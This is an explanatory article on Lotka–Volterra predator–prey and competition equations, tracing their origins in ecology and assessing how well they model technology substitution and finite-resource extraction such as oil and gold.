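# Lotka–Volterra predator–prey models of technology and resource use: where the analogy holds and where it breaks down

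## The predator–prey and competition equations

The Lotka–Volterra equations are coupled differential equations for the sizes of two or more populations that live together. Each population's growth rate depends on its own size and on the sizes of the others. Alfred Lotka, an American biologist and actuary, and Vito Volterra, an Italian mathematician, derived them separately in the 1920s while studying animals that eat plants or one another. Economists and engineers have since applied them to fishing fleets and fish, mining equipment and ore, islanders and their forests, and old and new technologies in the same market. Whether such an application makes sense depends on what each term of the equations stands for.

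### Herbivores, and the fish markets of the Adriatic

Lotka came to the problem from chemistry. In *Analytical Note on Certain Rhythmic Relations in Organic Systems*, Lotka (1920) considered a plant with a practically unlimited supply of nourishment and a herbivore that feeds on it. His earlier work had led him to expect any oscillation in such a system to die away, because an endless one seemed to require a very particular relation between the constants. To his "considerable surprise", the amounts of plant and herbivore oscillated indefinitely. He also pointed out that certain chains of chemical reactions obey equations of the same form, so the equations applied outside biology from the start.

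Volterra wanted to explain why less fishing would favour predators in particular. His son-in-law, the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona, had collected statistics on the fish caught at Trieste, Fiume (now Rijeka) and Venice between 1905 and 1923, as Ginoux (2018) recounts in *The Paradox of Vito Volterra's Predator-Prey Model*. Sharks, skates and their relatives, which eat other fish, made up a larger part of the catch around the First World War, when boats went out less. At Fiume their share rose from 12% in 1914 to 21 or 22% in the next three years and 36% in 1918, then fell to 11% by 1923, according to figures in *Lotka-Volterra Models* (Mahaffy, 2010), a set of university course notes. Volterra published his answer in Italian in 1926. The English version, *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species* (Volterra, 1928), includes a note acknowledging that Lotka had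 already treated the two-species case by other methods.

### From exponential growth to predator and prey

Take one population alone, in surroundings where nothing runs short. Write N for its size and N' for the rate at which N changes. If births and deaths per head stay the same however large the population gets, then

N' = rN

where r is the birth rate minus the death rate. This is exponential growth, which Thomas Malthus made famous in 1798. For positive r, the population doubles every 0.693/r units of time, without end.

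No real population keeps this up. In 1837 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst added a brake that tightens as the population grows:

N' = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the size at which the population stops growing. The bracket is the fraction of K still unused, which is close to one for a small population and zero when N reaches K. With r = 1 and K = 100, a population of 10 grows at a rate of 9 per unit of time, a population of 50 at a rate of 25, and a population of 90 at a rate of 9. Plotted against time, the population follows the S-shaped logistic curve.

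For predators and prey, Volterra went back to the exponential version, without the brake, and coupled two equations. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, they are

x' = ax − bxy

y' = dxy − cy

The term ax is the growth of the prey without predators. The term cy is the loss of predators through death. Predators in this model have no other food, so without prey they would decline exponentially. The other two terms both contain the product xy, which represents encounters between the species. Volterra reasoned that twice as many prey, or twice as many predators, would mean twice as many encounters. The coefficient b converts encounters into prey lost, and d converts them into predators gained, so bx is the number of prey one predator eats per unit of time and d/b is the number of new predators that result from each prey eaten. In the predator–prey form, the interaction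 coefficients are −b for the effect of the predators on the prey and +d for the effect of the prey on the predators.

### A worked example

The equations can be written as x' = x(a − by) and y' = y(dx − c), where x is the number of prey and y is the number of predators. Both populations stay constant if both species are absent or if both brackets are zero, which happens at y = a/b and x = c/d. With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 1.5 and d = 0.075, this second equilibrium has 10 predators and 20 prey.

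Oddly, the equilibrium number of prey depends only on the two coefficients in the predators' equation, and the equilibrium number of predators only on the two in the prey's equation. If the prey start to reproduce twice as fast, so that a = 2, the equilibrium number of prey stays at 20 and the number of predators doubles to 20.

Now start away from equilibrium, with 30 prey and 10 predators. The populations pass through four turning points and come back to where they began:

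| Turning point | Prey | Predators | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey at their highest | 30 | 10 | Prey fall, predators keep growing |
| Predators at their highest | 20 | 16.3 | Both fall |
| Prey at their lowest | 12.5 | 10 | Prey recover, predators keep falling |
| Predators at their lowest | 20 | 5.6 | Both grow |

The table shows why the predators peak after the prey. Predators multiply whenever there are more than 20 prey, whether the number of prey is rising or falling. After the prey peak at 30, the number of predators therefore keeps growing until the prey fall back to 20. In small cycles, the predators peak a quarter of a cycle after the prey.

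The populations return exactly to their starting point because the quantity dx − c ln x + by − a ln y stays constant. Its value here is about −4.15, and the populations can only move among states with that value, which form a closed loop around the equilibrium. Small loops take 2π/√(ac) units of time, about 5.1 in this example, and larger ones take somewhat longer. The formula does not include b or d, so the predators' hunting efficiency affects the population sizes but not the timing of small cycles.

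Volterra also proved that the averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values, here 20 prey and 10 predators, whatever the starting point. He used this to explain the change in the fish catches. Suppose boats remove both species at a rate of 0.2 per head. The prey's growth rate falls from 1 to 0.8 and the predators' death rate rises from 1.5 to 1.7, so the averages become 1.7/0.075, or 22.7 prey, and 0.8/0.1, or 8 predators. Fishing therefore lowers the average number of predators and raises the average number of prey. When the fishing stops, the predators' share of all fish rises from 26% to 33%, the same direction of change that D'Ancona had found in the markets. Volterra also showed that if boats remove fish faster than the prey can reproduce, here at a rate above 1, both species die out.

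### The competition form

Two populations can also harm each other without either eating the other, by drawing on the same limited supply. The competition form starts from two logistic equations and lets each population use up part of the other's room:

x₁' = r₁x₁(1 − (x₁ + αx₂)/K₁)

x₂' = r₂x₂(1 − (x₂ + βx₁)/K₂)

Here α measures how much of population 1's carrying capacity each member of population 2 takes up. If α = 0.5, two members of population 2 crowd population 1 as much as one of its own members would. Likewise, β measures how much of population 2's carrying capacity each member of population 1 takes up.

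Both forms are special cases of a single equation, and this is how they came to share a name. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, write it for any number of populations. For two, with the signs arranged so that a positive coefficient means a benefit, the first population obeys

x₁' = x₁(r₁ + a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂)

and the second an equation of the same shape. In the competition form, a₁₂ and a₂₁ are both negative. In the predator–prey form one is negative and the other positive, and a₁₁ and a₂₂, the effects of each population on itself, are zero.

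With the change of sign, the two populations compete and never cycle. They settle into a state where either one is extinct or both survive, depending on the coefficients and sometimes on the starting numbers. So when someone reports that "the Lotka–Volterra model" fits sales figures, the first thing to check is the signs. A good fit of the competition form is not evidence of anything like predation, and it gives no reason to expect booms and busts.

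### What Lotka and Volterra assumed

Volterra was open about the roughness of his starting point, and he relaxed several of these assumptions himself in later work. The classic predator–prey form needs all of them:

- Encounters are proportional to the product of the two population sizes. This is reasonable for animals that bump into each other at random in a well-stirred pond, and less so for a hunter that tracks its prey or for prey that hide.
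- Predators never become full. In the example a predator eats 2 prey per unit of time when there are 20 around, and it would eat 200 if there were 2,000.
- All individuals of a species are identical. Age and size make no difference. Volterra also treated numbers as continuous, so a population can fall to a thousandth of an animal and recover.
- There are no delays. A meal turns into new predators at once.
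- The coefficients are constant. There are no seasons, and neither species learns or changes.
- Nothing enters from outside or leaves. The predators have no second source of food, no migrants arrive, and the prey's own food never runs short.

A fixed resource such as an ore body breaks the model in a more basic way, because its growth term ax is zero.

### Why the cycles are fragile

In the classic equations, the initial populations determine the cycle. Starting from 30 prey and 10 predators, the prey population swings between 12.5 and 30 indefinitely. If a hard winter kills a few animals, the populations move to a different cycle and stay on it, without drifting back to the old one or towards the equilibrium. Mathematicians call such an equilibrium a neutral centre. A frictionless pendulum behaves the same way, and in both systems a little damping would make the swings die out.

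Crowding among the prey damps the swings. It can be modelled by replacing ax with the logistic term ax(1 − x/K), where K is the number of prey the surroundings can hold. If K is 100, the equilibrium moves to 20 prey and 8 predators, and each swing near it is only about 56% as large as the one before, so little oscillation remains after a few cycles. Even if K is 1,000, fifty times the equilibrium number of prey, the swings shrink by half about every thirteen cycles. Volterra proved that crowding has this effect and compared it to internal friction in a mechanical system. Mahaffy calls the classic model "structurally unstable" because a small change to the equations can make the populations spiral inwards or outwards.

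The outward spiral comes from predators that get full. In the late 1950s, the entomologist Crawford Stanley Holling studied this with an artificial hunt, which Ginoux describes. A blindfolded assistant tapped around a three-foot-square table for one minute, searching for sandpaper discs and removing each one she found. Holling varied the number of discs from 4 to 256. She picked up more discs when there were more on the table, but the increases got smaller because removing each disc took time.

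Deng, in *Lecture Notes on Predation Functional Forms*, gives the algebra. If each catch takes a handling time h, a predator that catches n prey in a total time T has only T − hn left for searching. So n = bx(T − hn), which rearranges to a feeding rate of

n/T = bx/(1 + bhx)

With b = 0.1 and h = 0.25, a predator surrounded by 20 prey eats 1.33 per unit of time instead of 2, and it can't eat more than 4 however many prey there are. The ecologist Per Lundberg (2012) explains that this levelling off tends to destabilise the system, because each prey's risk of being eaten falls as prey become more numerous. A surge in prey therefore continues.

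In 1963 Michael Rosenzweig and Robert MacArthur put crowded prey and saturating predators into the same model. For some values of the coefficients, the inward and outward tendencies balance on a single loop, called a limit cycle. The populations approach this loop from any starting point where both are present, except the equilibrium itself, and the size of their swings on it depends only on the coefficients. Getz and Salter (2026) use this sequence, from the neutral centre through logistic prey to limit cycles, to teach students that models are arguments to be tested and sometimes replaced. A regular cycle that recovers its old size after a disturbance is evidence against the classic equations, even though it looks like the textbook cycle.

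### How the equations fared in ecology

The predator–prey model was never exact even in biology, the field it was borrowed from. The Moscow biologist Georgii Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), tested it with two single-celled animals, *Paramecium* and its predator *Didinium*. He put five *Paramecium* into a small tube of oat broth and added three *Didinium* two days later. The predators multiplied, ate all the *Paramecium* and starved. Gause got the same result repeatedly, including in larger vessels with hundreds of thousands of animals. He concluded that the model failed because it left out the way hungry *Didinium* keep dividing into smaller and smaller individuals that can still hunt. In a medium without prey, three *Didinium* became about seven within a day.

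When Gause gave the *Paramecium* a refuge, a layer of sediment that *Didinium* could not enter, identical tubes produced different outcomes. In one batch of 25, the predators had died out in eight tubes after six days, and only prey remained. Repeated cycles appeared only when he added one animal of each species every third day. He concluded that the oscillations came from this outside interference and not from predation alone.

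Gause got closer to Volterra's cycles soon afterwards, with *Paramecium* feeding on yeast, but much of the result came from parameters he set by hand. In *Experimental Demonstration of Volterra's Periodic Oscillations in the Numbers of Animals* (1935), he describes setting the yeast growth rate, a, by multiplying the surviving yeast by a chosen factor each day. In a second experiment, he set the *Paramecium* death rate, c, by diluting them. The experiments show that the encounter terms can behave roughly as Volterra supposed, although Gause's estimates of the encounter coefficient b ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 within one series.

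Decades later, *Didinium* was still difficult to keep alive with its prey. In *Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum*, Luckinbill (1973) kept the two species together longer by adding methyl cellulose, which made them meet less often. The oscillations then grew larger over time, which Luckinbill attributed to a delay in the predators' response, another factor that Lotka and Volterra had left out.

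Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin. The Fiume figures show one rise and one fall, which fits Volterra's result about averages but cannot test his result about cycles. Other scientists attacked the interpretation of those statistics, and according to Ginoux, D'Ancona himself came to doubt it. The usual textbook example is the Hudson's Bay Company's fur records, in which the numbers of lynx and snowshoe hare pelts rise and fall together about every ten years. Mahaffy fits the classic equations to the pelts of 1900–1920, with a typical error of just under 4,000 in series that reach 77,000. This fit gives only limited support to the equations, because they have six adjustable numbers (four rates and two starting values) and the data cover only two cycles.

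Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues gave the best demonstration of lasting cycles in *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system* (2020). They kept rotifers, which are tiny aquatic animals, with the algae they eat, under constant conditions and with a steady inflow of nutrients. One culture ran for more than a year and went through over 50 cycles, or about 300 predator generations. The rotifers lagged the algae by 93 degrees on average, close to the predicted quarter cycle of 90 degrees. The basic mechanism is therefore real. However, these were limit cycles, which returned to their usual rhythm after irregular spells, and they died out when Blasius and colleagues flushed the culture with fresh medium faster.

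The competition form did better at predicting the outcome. In Gause's experiments with pairs of species on a steady food supply, one species always displaced the other, as the theory led him to expect. But the coefficients changed with the conditions. In a thin oat broth, each *Stylonychia*, another single-celled animal, limited the growth of *Paramecium* as much as 5.5 additional *Paramecium* would, while a *Paramecium* hardly affected *Stylonychia* at all. In a richer broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* had the strong effect. When Gause grew two species of *Paramecium* together, the effect of one on the other changed sign within days. At first it helped the other grow, but it held the other back once food ran short.

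## How technologies could behave like populations

Gause could count his animals and watch them divide, eat and starve, but with machines it is less obvious what to count or what reproduction would mean. A Lotka–Volterra model of technologies needs a counterpart for each of five things: individuals, growth in proportion to their number, death, a shared limit and encounters. Some technologies have all five, and others have hardly any.

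### What plays the part of birth, death and food

The individuals are usually the units in use, such as cars on the road. In *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, the energy modeller Jean-François Mercure (2013) counts the machines that provide a service, such as ovens, rather than their output, such as loaves of bread. This works as long as the units are similar. Between the end of the eighteenth century and 1970, the number of American merchant ships only doubled, from about 25,000 to almost 50,000, while their total tonnage grew almost a hundredfold, according to Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*. A count of ships would miss most of that growth, so Nakicenovic uses tonnage instead. But tonnage is less like a count of individuals, because ships are built and scrapped whole.

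Animal populations naturally grow in proportion to their size because animals produce more animals. A technology can grow in a similar way when the money from this year's sales, of cars for example, pays for the factories that make next year's. If firms reinvest a steady fraction of their revenue, capacity grows in proportion to sales. Buyers also tend to choose what they have seen other people use, so sales can rise with the number already in use. Both mechanisms fail when the money comes from elsewhere. If a government orders a hundred reactors, the number built has little to do with how many already exist. The first units of any technology also need outside money, since there are no earlier sales to reinvest.

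In this analogy, a machine dies when it is scrapped, after an accident, a breakdown or an owner's decision that repairs cost too much. The classic equations have a constant death rate per head, which fits accidents better than wear, because owners are more likely to scrap an old car than a new one. Depreciation in a company's accounts is a poor measure of scrapping, since a truck with zero book value may run for years. Some technologies have no clear lifetime. For software, *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (Mercure, 2012) uses the time people take to change a habit, which is harder to measure than the age of a scrapped car.

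Rival products usually share a limited number of customers. Producers can also share a limited supply of materials. *A Model for Competition of Technologies for Limiting Resources*, by Mustafin and Kantarbayeva, treats firms as the individuals in a population. New firms enter in proportion to output, ruined firms leave, and all firms depend on resources that flow in from outside the industry. Technologies can coexist if each is the most efficient user of a different resource. A fixed limit on market size is wrong when a new technology enlarges the market. American motor vehicles of the 1930s covered 35 miles a day or more, compared with 10 to 20 for horse-drawn vehicles, so businesses could reach customers farther away. A carrying capacity for motor vehicles based on the demand for horses would have been far too low.

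The closest equivalent to an encounter is a purchase, when someone whose old machine has worn out finds a new one for sale. For an oil rig, it is a successful search for oil. The product xy represents random encounters, so it is inaccurate when people know where to look. Geologists direct rigs to promising rock, and a buyer who can compare every machine online may choose one that few people own yet.

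### From sales and scrapyards to the equations

Mercure's 2013 paper goes further than matching up terms. It begins with the ages of machines and factories and derives Lotka–Volterra equations from them.

The first ingredient is scrapping. Let ℓ(a) be the probability that a unit is still in use at age a. The number of units in use today is the sum of all past years' sales, each multiplied by the fraction that has survived. The number scrapped this year is a similar sum, with each year's sales multiplied by the fraction of those units scrapped at their current age. The average lifetime τ is the area under the curve of ℓ(a).

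Production has the same structure. For every unit it sells, an industry buys R units of production capital. Each unit of capital makes nothing until it is ready, then produces at a steady rate until it wears out, making Φ units on average over its life. This year's capacity is therefore also a sum over past sales. Each sale funds capital that will make RΦ units, so the industry can expand only if RΦ is greater than one, just as an animal population grows only if each member leaves more than one descendant.

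Now suppose a unit of technology 2 wears out. Given a free choice, its owner would replace it with technology 1 with probability F₁₂, which depends on the costs of the two and on how much buyers differ. But the owner can buy only what the local shop stocks, and Mercure assumes that the chance of finding technology 1 there equals its share of total production capacity. The number of units that switch from technology 2 to technology 1 in a year is

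(technology 2 units scrapped) × (technology 1's share of capacity) × F₁₂

This formula is awkward because scrapping and capacity both depend on the whole history of sales. Mercure removes the history with two approximations. Adding up many years of sales smooths out fluctuations, so the exact weight of each year matters little. The number of technology 2 units scrapped per year is then roughly N₂/τ₂, the number in use divided by the lifetime. If production lines also last about as long as the machines they make, the capacity for technology 1 is roughly N₁/t₁, where t₁ is the time its industry needs to expand. Multiplying the two gives a term proportional to N₁N₂, the same product that Volterra used for encounters. It appears here because a switch requires both a worn-out old machine and a factory that can supply the new one.

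Subtracting the switches in the other direction gives the net change. With S for each technology's share of the units in use, the result is

S₁' = αS₁S₂

S₂' = −αS₁S₂

If the two technologies have the same lifetime and their industries can expand equally fast, α = (F₁₂ − F₂₁)/τ. For example, if machines last ten years and 80% of buyers prefer the new kind, α is 0.06 per year, and the new technology takes about 77 years to go from 1% of the market to half. Even if every buyer preferred it, this would take 46 years, because almost no shops stock it at first.

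With several technologies, each share changes by a sum of such terms, one for each rival. Evolutionary game theorists call this the replicator equation. The two coefficients in each pair have opposite signs, as in the predator–prey model, but neither technology has a growth or death term of its own, so their shares don't cycle. With two technologies, the preferred one's share rises along a logistic curve towards 100%.

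The derivation explains where the product of the two populations comes from, a term that most users of the equations take from biology without comment. It gives a weaker account of how fast one technology replaces another. In the 2012 paper, which used an earlier and simpler version, Mercure found the changeovers too slow and multiplied the rates by ten, postulating that the fastest possible fall in share from 99% to 1% should take one lifetime. Mercure did not get that factor from production data, and in 2013 still listed full validation against historical data as future work.

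Mercure's own conditions also exclude many cases. Phones don't last long enough compared with the factories that make them, and houses and bridges last too long. Power plants, which last 20 to 80 years, suit the theory better. The 2012 version uses their building times of one to seven years to set how fast each industry can expand. The theory requires firms to keep reinvesting for as long as the product sells, and the model breaks down if a firm drops a profitable product. The 2012 version also rules out early scrapping. Neither version generates new technologies, which enter the calculation only once they exist.

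Logistic curves are a special case in this theory. They appear when only two technologies compete, or when buyers find one technology far more or far less attractive than all the others. With three or more closely matched competitors, the shares follow other paths.

### Adoptions as random events

*Comeback kids* (Wang, Foucart and Wan, 2016) derives the equations from individual decisions instead of factories. A birth is somebody adopting a technology, and a death is an adopter giving it up. Each adopter brings in new ones at an average rate b and drops out at an average rate d, and every competing adopter in the market raises the dropout rate a little. These events happen at random times, and to simulate them, a computer picks an adopter, waits a random time and then chooses at random between a birth and a death.

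Chance matters a lot when a technology has few adopters. If b = 1, d = 0.8 and there is no competition, the technology should grow on average, but it has an 80% chance of dying out if it starts with a single adopter. With 10 adopters the chance is about 11%, and with 100 it is practically zero. Random ups and downs average out as the population gets larger. Wang and colleagues use established theorems to show that the numbers then approach those given by the logistic equation for one technology and by the competition form for two. They also cite John Fisher and Robert Pry, whose 1971 paper made the logistic curve a standard model of technological substitution. Fisher and Pry advised against using the curve before the new technology has reached a few percent of the market.

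The proof assumes that each adopter brings in others at a constant rate. It shows that the equations follow from this behaviour, but not whether buyers behave this way. Mercure at least offers reinvested revenue as a reason they might.

Wang and colleagues add direct switching between technologies, which they call migration, and the arrival of new ones, which they call mutation. Old technologies can then come back. Vinyl records competed closely with CDs, and CDs with digital music, but vinyl and digital music are too different to be close rivals. When digital music displaced the CD, vinyl could grow again, and Americans bought more than 9.2 million records in 2014, 52% more than the year before. In the model, the comeback depends on setting competition between non-neighbours, here vinyl and digital music, to exactly zero, an assumption that the sales figures illustrate but don't test.

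### Three strengths of analogy

An analogy between technologies and animals is strongest when the two share a mechanism. In both, individuals multiply, die and meet, and the coefficients are rates that somebody could measure by following those individuals. The analogy is weaker when the same equation fits the numbers but its terms don't stand for any events. It is weakest when the two only have curves of a similar shape, such as an S or a hump.

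Modellers have not always been clear about which of these they were claiming. *Transfer and templates in scientific modeling* (Houkes and Zwart, 2012) compares two ways of borrowing the competition equations. Some researchers translate term by term, treating technologies as yeast cultures and a saturated market as the carrying capacity. Others, such as Pier Paolo Saviotti and G. S. Mani in 1995, first describe an economic mechanism, including obsolescence and learning from production, and then use the equations to summarise it. Christopher Farrell, who fitted the equations to ballpoint pens replacing fountain pens, cautioned in 1993 that "there is no specific mechanism behind these equations". But *Embedding and customizing templates in cross-disciplinary modeling* (Houkes, 2023) points out that users of the equations also adopt the idea of interacting populations, and often constant coefficients,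 although every interaction between technologies may happen through human decisions.

**Oil rigs** resemble predators in that companies can build them with oil revenue and scrap them when they wear out. Unlike prey, oil does not reproduce, so its equation loses the growth term and becomes x' = −bxy. The stock can only fall, and the number of rigs can rise and fall only once. Any repeated booms in drilling must have a cause outside these equations, such as the price of oil.

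**Cars replacing horses** come closer to behaving like populations. The United States had four motor vehicles in 1895 and 8,000 in 1900. By Nakicenovic's count, cars made up 1% of road vehicles shortly after 1900 and 50% in 1917, and in 1930 there were 23 million cars and only 0.3 million horses and mules outside farms. The shares follow logistic curves closely. The order of events is more telling, because cars reached half of vehicle production in 1914 and nearly all of it by 1924, several years before they reached the same shares of the vehicles in use. Births and deaths would produce this lag, since sales change first and the stock follows as old vehicles disappear.

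The speed is harder to explain. Cars went from 1% to half in about 15 years, compared with 46 years in the worked example with unanimous buyers. Mercure's formula would match only if the car industry expanded several times faster than the supply of horses and carriages, or if the old vehicles wore out well before ten years. The records are also poor. Nakicenovic uses horses as a stand-in for horse-drawn vehicles, although many wagons needed more than one horse, and leaves out some 22 million farm animals. The total number of road vehicles grew by about 4.2% a year throughout, so the limit was not fixed. The sociologist Frank Geels objected that electric trams and bicycles had also influenced the rise of the car. Mercure accepts that a third competitor is nearly always present and adds more technologies to the equations.

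Market shares are much weaker evidence of interaction than numbers of units. Suppose the number of refrigerators in Brazil grows by 5% a year and the number of bicycles in Norway by 30%. The bicycles' share of the combined total, S₁, follows a logistic curve from 1% to half in a little over 21 years. Together with the refrigerators' share, S₂, it exactly satisfies the equations S₁' = αS₁S₂ and S₂' = −αS₁S₂, even though neither product has any effect on the other. This happens whenever two quantities grow at different constant rates. The horse data don't have this problem because the number of horses itself collapsed. The problem matters for studies like *The hybrid dilemma* (2025), which classifies the relationship between hybrid and battery-electric cars by the signs of the estimated coefficients. Those signs are informative only if interaction can be distinguished from independent growth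 in the data.

**Engine efficiency** has no births or deaths. In 1997 Carl Pistorius and James Utterback adapted the equations to the interaction of two technologies, and *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes their variables as measures of performance. Efficiency is such a measure, not a count of engines, so scrapping one engine doesn't lower the best efficiency on the market. A coefficient might reflect engineers working harder because a rival is catching up, but that mechanism is research, not reproduction. Progress can also come in jumps with long pauses between them, and the same review covers a separate "step and wait" model for that pattern. The average efficiency of all engines in use depends on a population, since it changes as owners replace old engines with new ones, but it isn't a population itself.

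### People plan, and fish don't

People who make and buy machines think ahead, copy each other, combine parts of rival designs and sometimes own both rivals. Human decisions were central to the economist Edith Penrose's 1952 attack on biological analogies in the theory of the firm, which Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* Penrose argued that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms and organisms do not, because firms grow through motives and choices such as the search for profit. She also worried that such analogies gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from public policy. She later became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics.

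The economist Armen Alchian, whom Penrose criticized, proposed an analysis that did not depend on motivation or foresight in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), he argues that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their reasoning. The same argument can be made for the Lotka–Volterra equations, which contain only aggregate rates. If a million buyers think hard about their next vehicle and 80% of them choose a car, F is 0.8, and the equations don't need to include their reasons.

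That reply holds only if the rates stay constant or change in a way the modeller can specify, and Alchian's argument about survivors gives no reason to expect this. Imitation among buyers is a minor problem, since buying what the neighbours drive is one reason sales grow with the number in use. Planning is a bigger problem. A carmaker that expects electric cars to take over may stop investing in engine plants while petrol cars still sell well, so R falls before the population does. Buyers may delay a purchase because they expect a better model next year. A subsidy for scrapping old cars shortens τ.

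Copying and recombining designs change F, and small changes in F can have large effects. In the worked example with ten-year lifetimes, suppose the makers of the old machine copy the best feature of the new one, and the share of buyers who prefer the new one drops from 80% to 45%. Then α falls from 0.06 to −0.01, and the old technology starts to regain market share. Mercure's model can allow for gradual improvement by letting costs fall as production accumulates, but not for a design nobody has thought of yet. Recombination also makes the populations harder to separate. A hybrid car combines parts of petrol and electric cars, so the estimated coefficients depend on whether the modeller counts it with one of them or separately.

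Common ownership undermines Mercure's explicit assumption that each industry reinvests only its own income. A company that sells both products can pay for the new one with the old one's profits, delay it to protect existing sales, or withdraw the old one early. Marketing researchers call it cannibalisation when a company's new product takes sales from its old one, and *On inverse product cannibalisation* (2018) uses a Lotka–Volterra model to describe asymmetric competition in information and communication technologies. The equations can still fit such sales, but the coefficients then partly reflect company policy, which managers can change at any time.

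## Extraction equipment as predator, a finite resource as prey

Bardi and Lavacchi (2009), in *A Simple Interpretation of Hubbert's Model of Resource Exploitation*, worked out how the predator–prey model behaves when the prey is a resource like gold or oil, which does not regenerate and so has no growth term. They wanted a mechanism for the Hubbert curve, the symmetric bell-shaped path that the geologist M. King Hubbert had proposed in the 1950s for American oil production. Hubbert had based the curve on production figures, without a theory of why companies would follow it.

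### The equations, term by term

Write R for the resource stock, such as the barrels of oil still in a field, and C for the capital engaged in extracting it. Then

R' = −k₁CR

C' = k₂CR − k₃C

The term k₁CR is production, for example in barrels per year. Production doubles if either the number of rigs or the amount of oil left in the field doubles. Output per rig, k₁R, falls as the field empties because companies extract the easiest deposits first.

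The term k₂CR is new capital. Companies sell what they extract and spend part of the revenue on more equipment, so each unit extracted leads to k₂/k₁ units of capital. This ratio is constant only if the price and the share of revenue reinvested are constant. The last term, k₃C, is capital lost to wear and obsolescence. If k₃ is 0.05 per year, equipment lasts 20 years on average.

In the model, all new capital after the start comes from the resource itself. Real oil companies also borrow, and investors bring in money from other industries. Bardi and Lavacchi accept this and add that outside money or better technique can delay the peak, increase the total extracted and make the bell curve lopsided. They recommend the model for a single resource in a stable market, such as oil in the United States excluding Alaska and Hawaii, and not for world oil.

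### Why production peaks before capital

Capital grows while k₂R exceeds k₃, that is, while each unit of equipment yields more than enough to replace itself. Capital peaks when R falls to k₃/k₂.

Production depends on C and R together. Its growth rate is the growth rate of capital, k₂R − k₃, minus the rate at which the resource shrinks, k₁C. Production therefore peaks when

k₂R − k₃ = k₁C

The right-hand side is positive, so capital is still growing at that moment. In any boom that follows these equations, capital peaks after production.

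Bardi and Lavacchi's verbal explanation doesn't quite match this. They write that production peaks because capital, not the resource, runs out. But in their equations, companies own more equipment than ever when production peaks, and they are still adding to it. Output falls because the yield per rig is dropping faster than the number of rigs is rising. The capital stock shrinks only later, which makes the decline steeper.

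To find out how much of the resource remains at the end, divide the second equation by the first. Time drops out, and capital becomes a function of what is left:

C = C₀ + (k₂/k₁)(R₀ − R) − (k₃/k₁) ln(R₀/R)

Here R₀ and C₀ are the starting stocks. The logarithm grows without limit as R approaches zero, so C falls to zero while R is still positive. The industry closes because its returns are too low, and the rest of the resource stays in the ground.

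If k₃ is zero, equipment never wears out and the logarithm disappears. Capital then follows a logistic curve, levelling off without ever declining, and production follows the slope of that curve, which is exactly the Hubbert curve. With any wear, the production curve is only nearly symmetric, and an industry that started small reaches peak production with more than half the resource left. *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation* (Canuto and Mazza, 2021) also studies these equations as a limiting case of the Lotka–Volterra model.

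### A worked example

All three columns use k₁ = k₂ = 1 and start with one unit of the resource and 0.01 units of capital. They differ only in how fast equipment wears out.

| | k₃ = 0 | k₃ = 0.2 | k₃ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of production peak | 4.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Highest production | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Resource left at production peak | about half | 54% | 70% |
| Time of capital peak | never | 7.6 | 9.3 |
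| Resource left at capital peak | – | 20% | 60% |
| Resource left at the end | none | 0.7% | 31% |

The industry extracts almost all of the resource when k₃ is 0.2. At 0.6, equipment pays for its own replacement only while more than 60% of the resource remains, and 31% is never extracted. If k₃ were above 1, capital would shrink from the beginning. Spending the profits elsewhere has a similar effect to faster wear. If owners halve the share of revenue they reinvest, k₂ falls to 0.5. With k₃ at 0.2, capital then peaks when 40% of the resource is left instead of 20%.

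Perissi, Lavacchi and Bardi (2021) point out in *The Role of Energy Return on Energy Invested* that epidemiologists have used the same equations since 1927. In the standard epidemic model, R is the number of people who can still catch a disease, C is the number who are infectious, and k₃ is the rate at which they recover. Production corresponds to new infections, which peak before the number of infectious people does. The capital peak corresponds to the herd immunity threshold, and the oil left in the ground corresponds to the people who never catch the disease. Anything that spreads by using up a fixed supply can produce the same pair of curves, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of predation in particular.

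Perissi, Lavacchi and Bardi (2023), in *Peaking Dynamics of the Production Cycle of a Nonrenewable Resource*, fitted predator–prey equations to a chain reaction of mousetraps. They set 50 traps, loaded each with two wooden balls and dropped in one more ball to start the reaction. The rate at which traps went off peaked after about 1.2 seconds, and the number of balls in the air peaked after 1.5 seconds. According to the fitted constants, the number of balls in the air should peak when about 27 traps are still set, and the actual number was about 26. The agreement is partly built in because the constants were fitted to the same runs, but it still shows that the equations can describe this kind of feedback when encounters are random collisions.

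### Gold and oil wells

Many formulas can produce a single bell-shaped curve. Bardi and Lavacchi got a good fit to oil production in the lower 48 states, but they say this does not confirm the model. Their real test was to fit production and capital at the same time. Few industries publish the total capital used to extract one resource, so Bardi and Lavacchi used proxies that should rise and fall with it.

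The Californian gold rush began around 1848, and its most active phase lasted about ten years. Bardi and Lavacchi measured production by the dollar value of the gold and capital by the number of miners, which is a reasonable proxy when most miners own a shovel and a pan. The model fits the first years well. Later, production levelled off instead of falling to zero, because companies went on mining with industrial methods. The equations cannot represent this second industry.

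South African gold production peaked in 1970 and the number of miners in 1990. Bardi and Lavacchi fitted the model using the mass of ore mined, rather than the number of miners, as capital. They describe the result as approximate, and the model could not reproduce the early decades. Ore is an odd measure of capital, because gold production is the mass of ore multiplied by its gold content. If ore peaks after gold, the gold content must have been falling. That is good evidence that the miners had used up the richest rock, but it doesn't show that profits from gold paid for the equipment.

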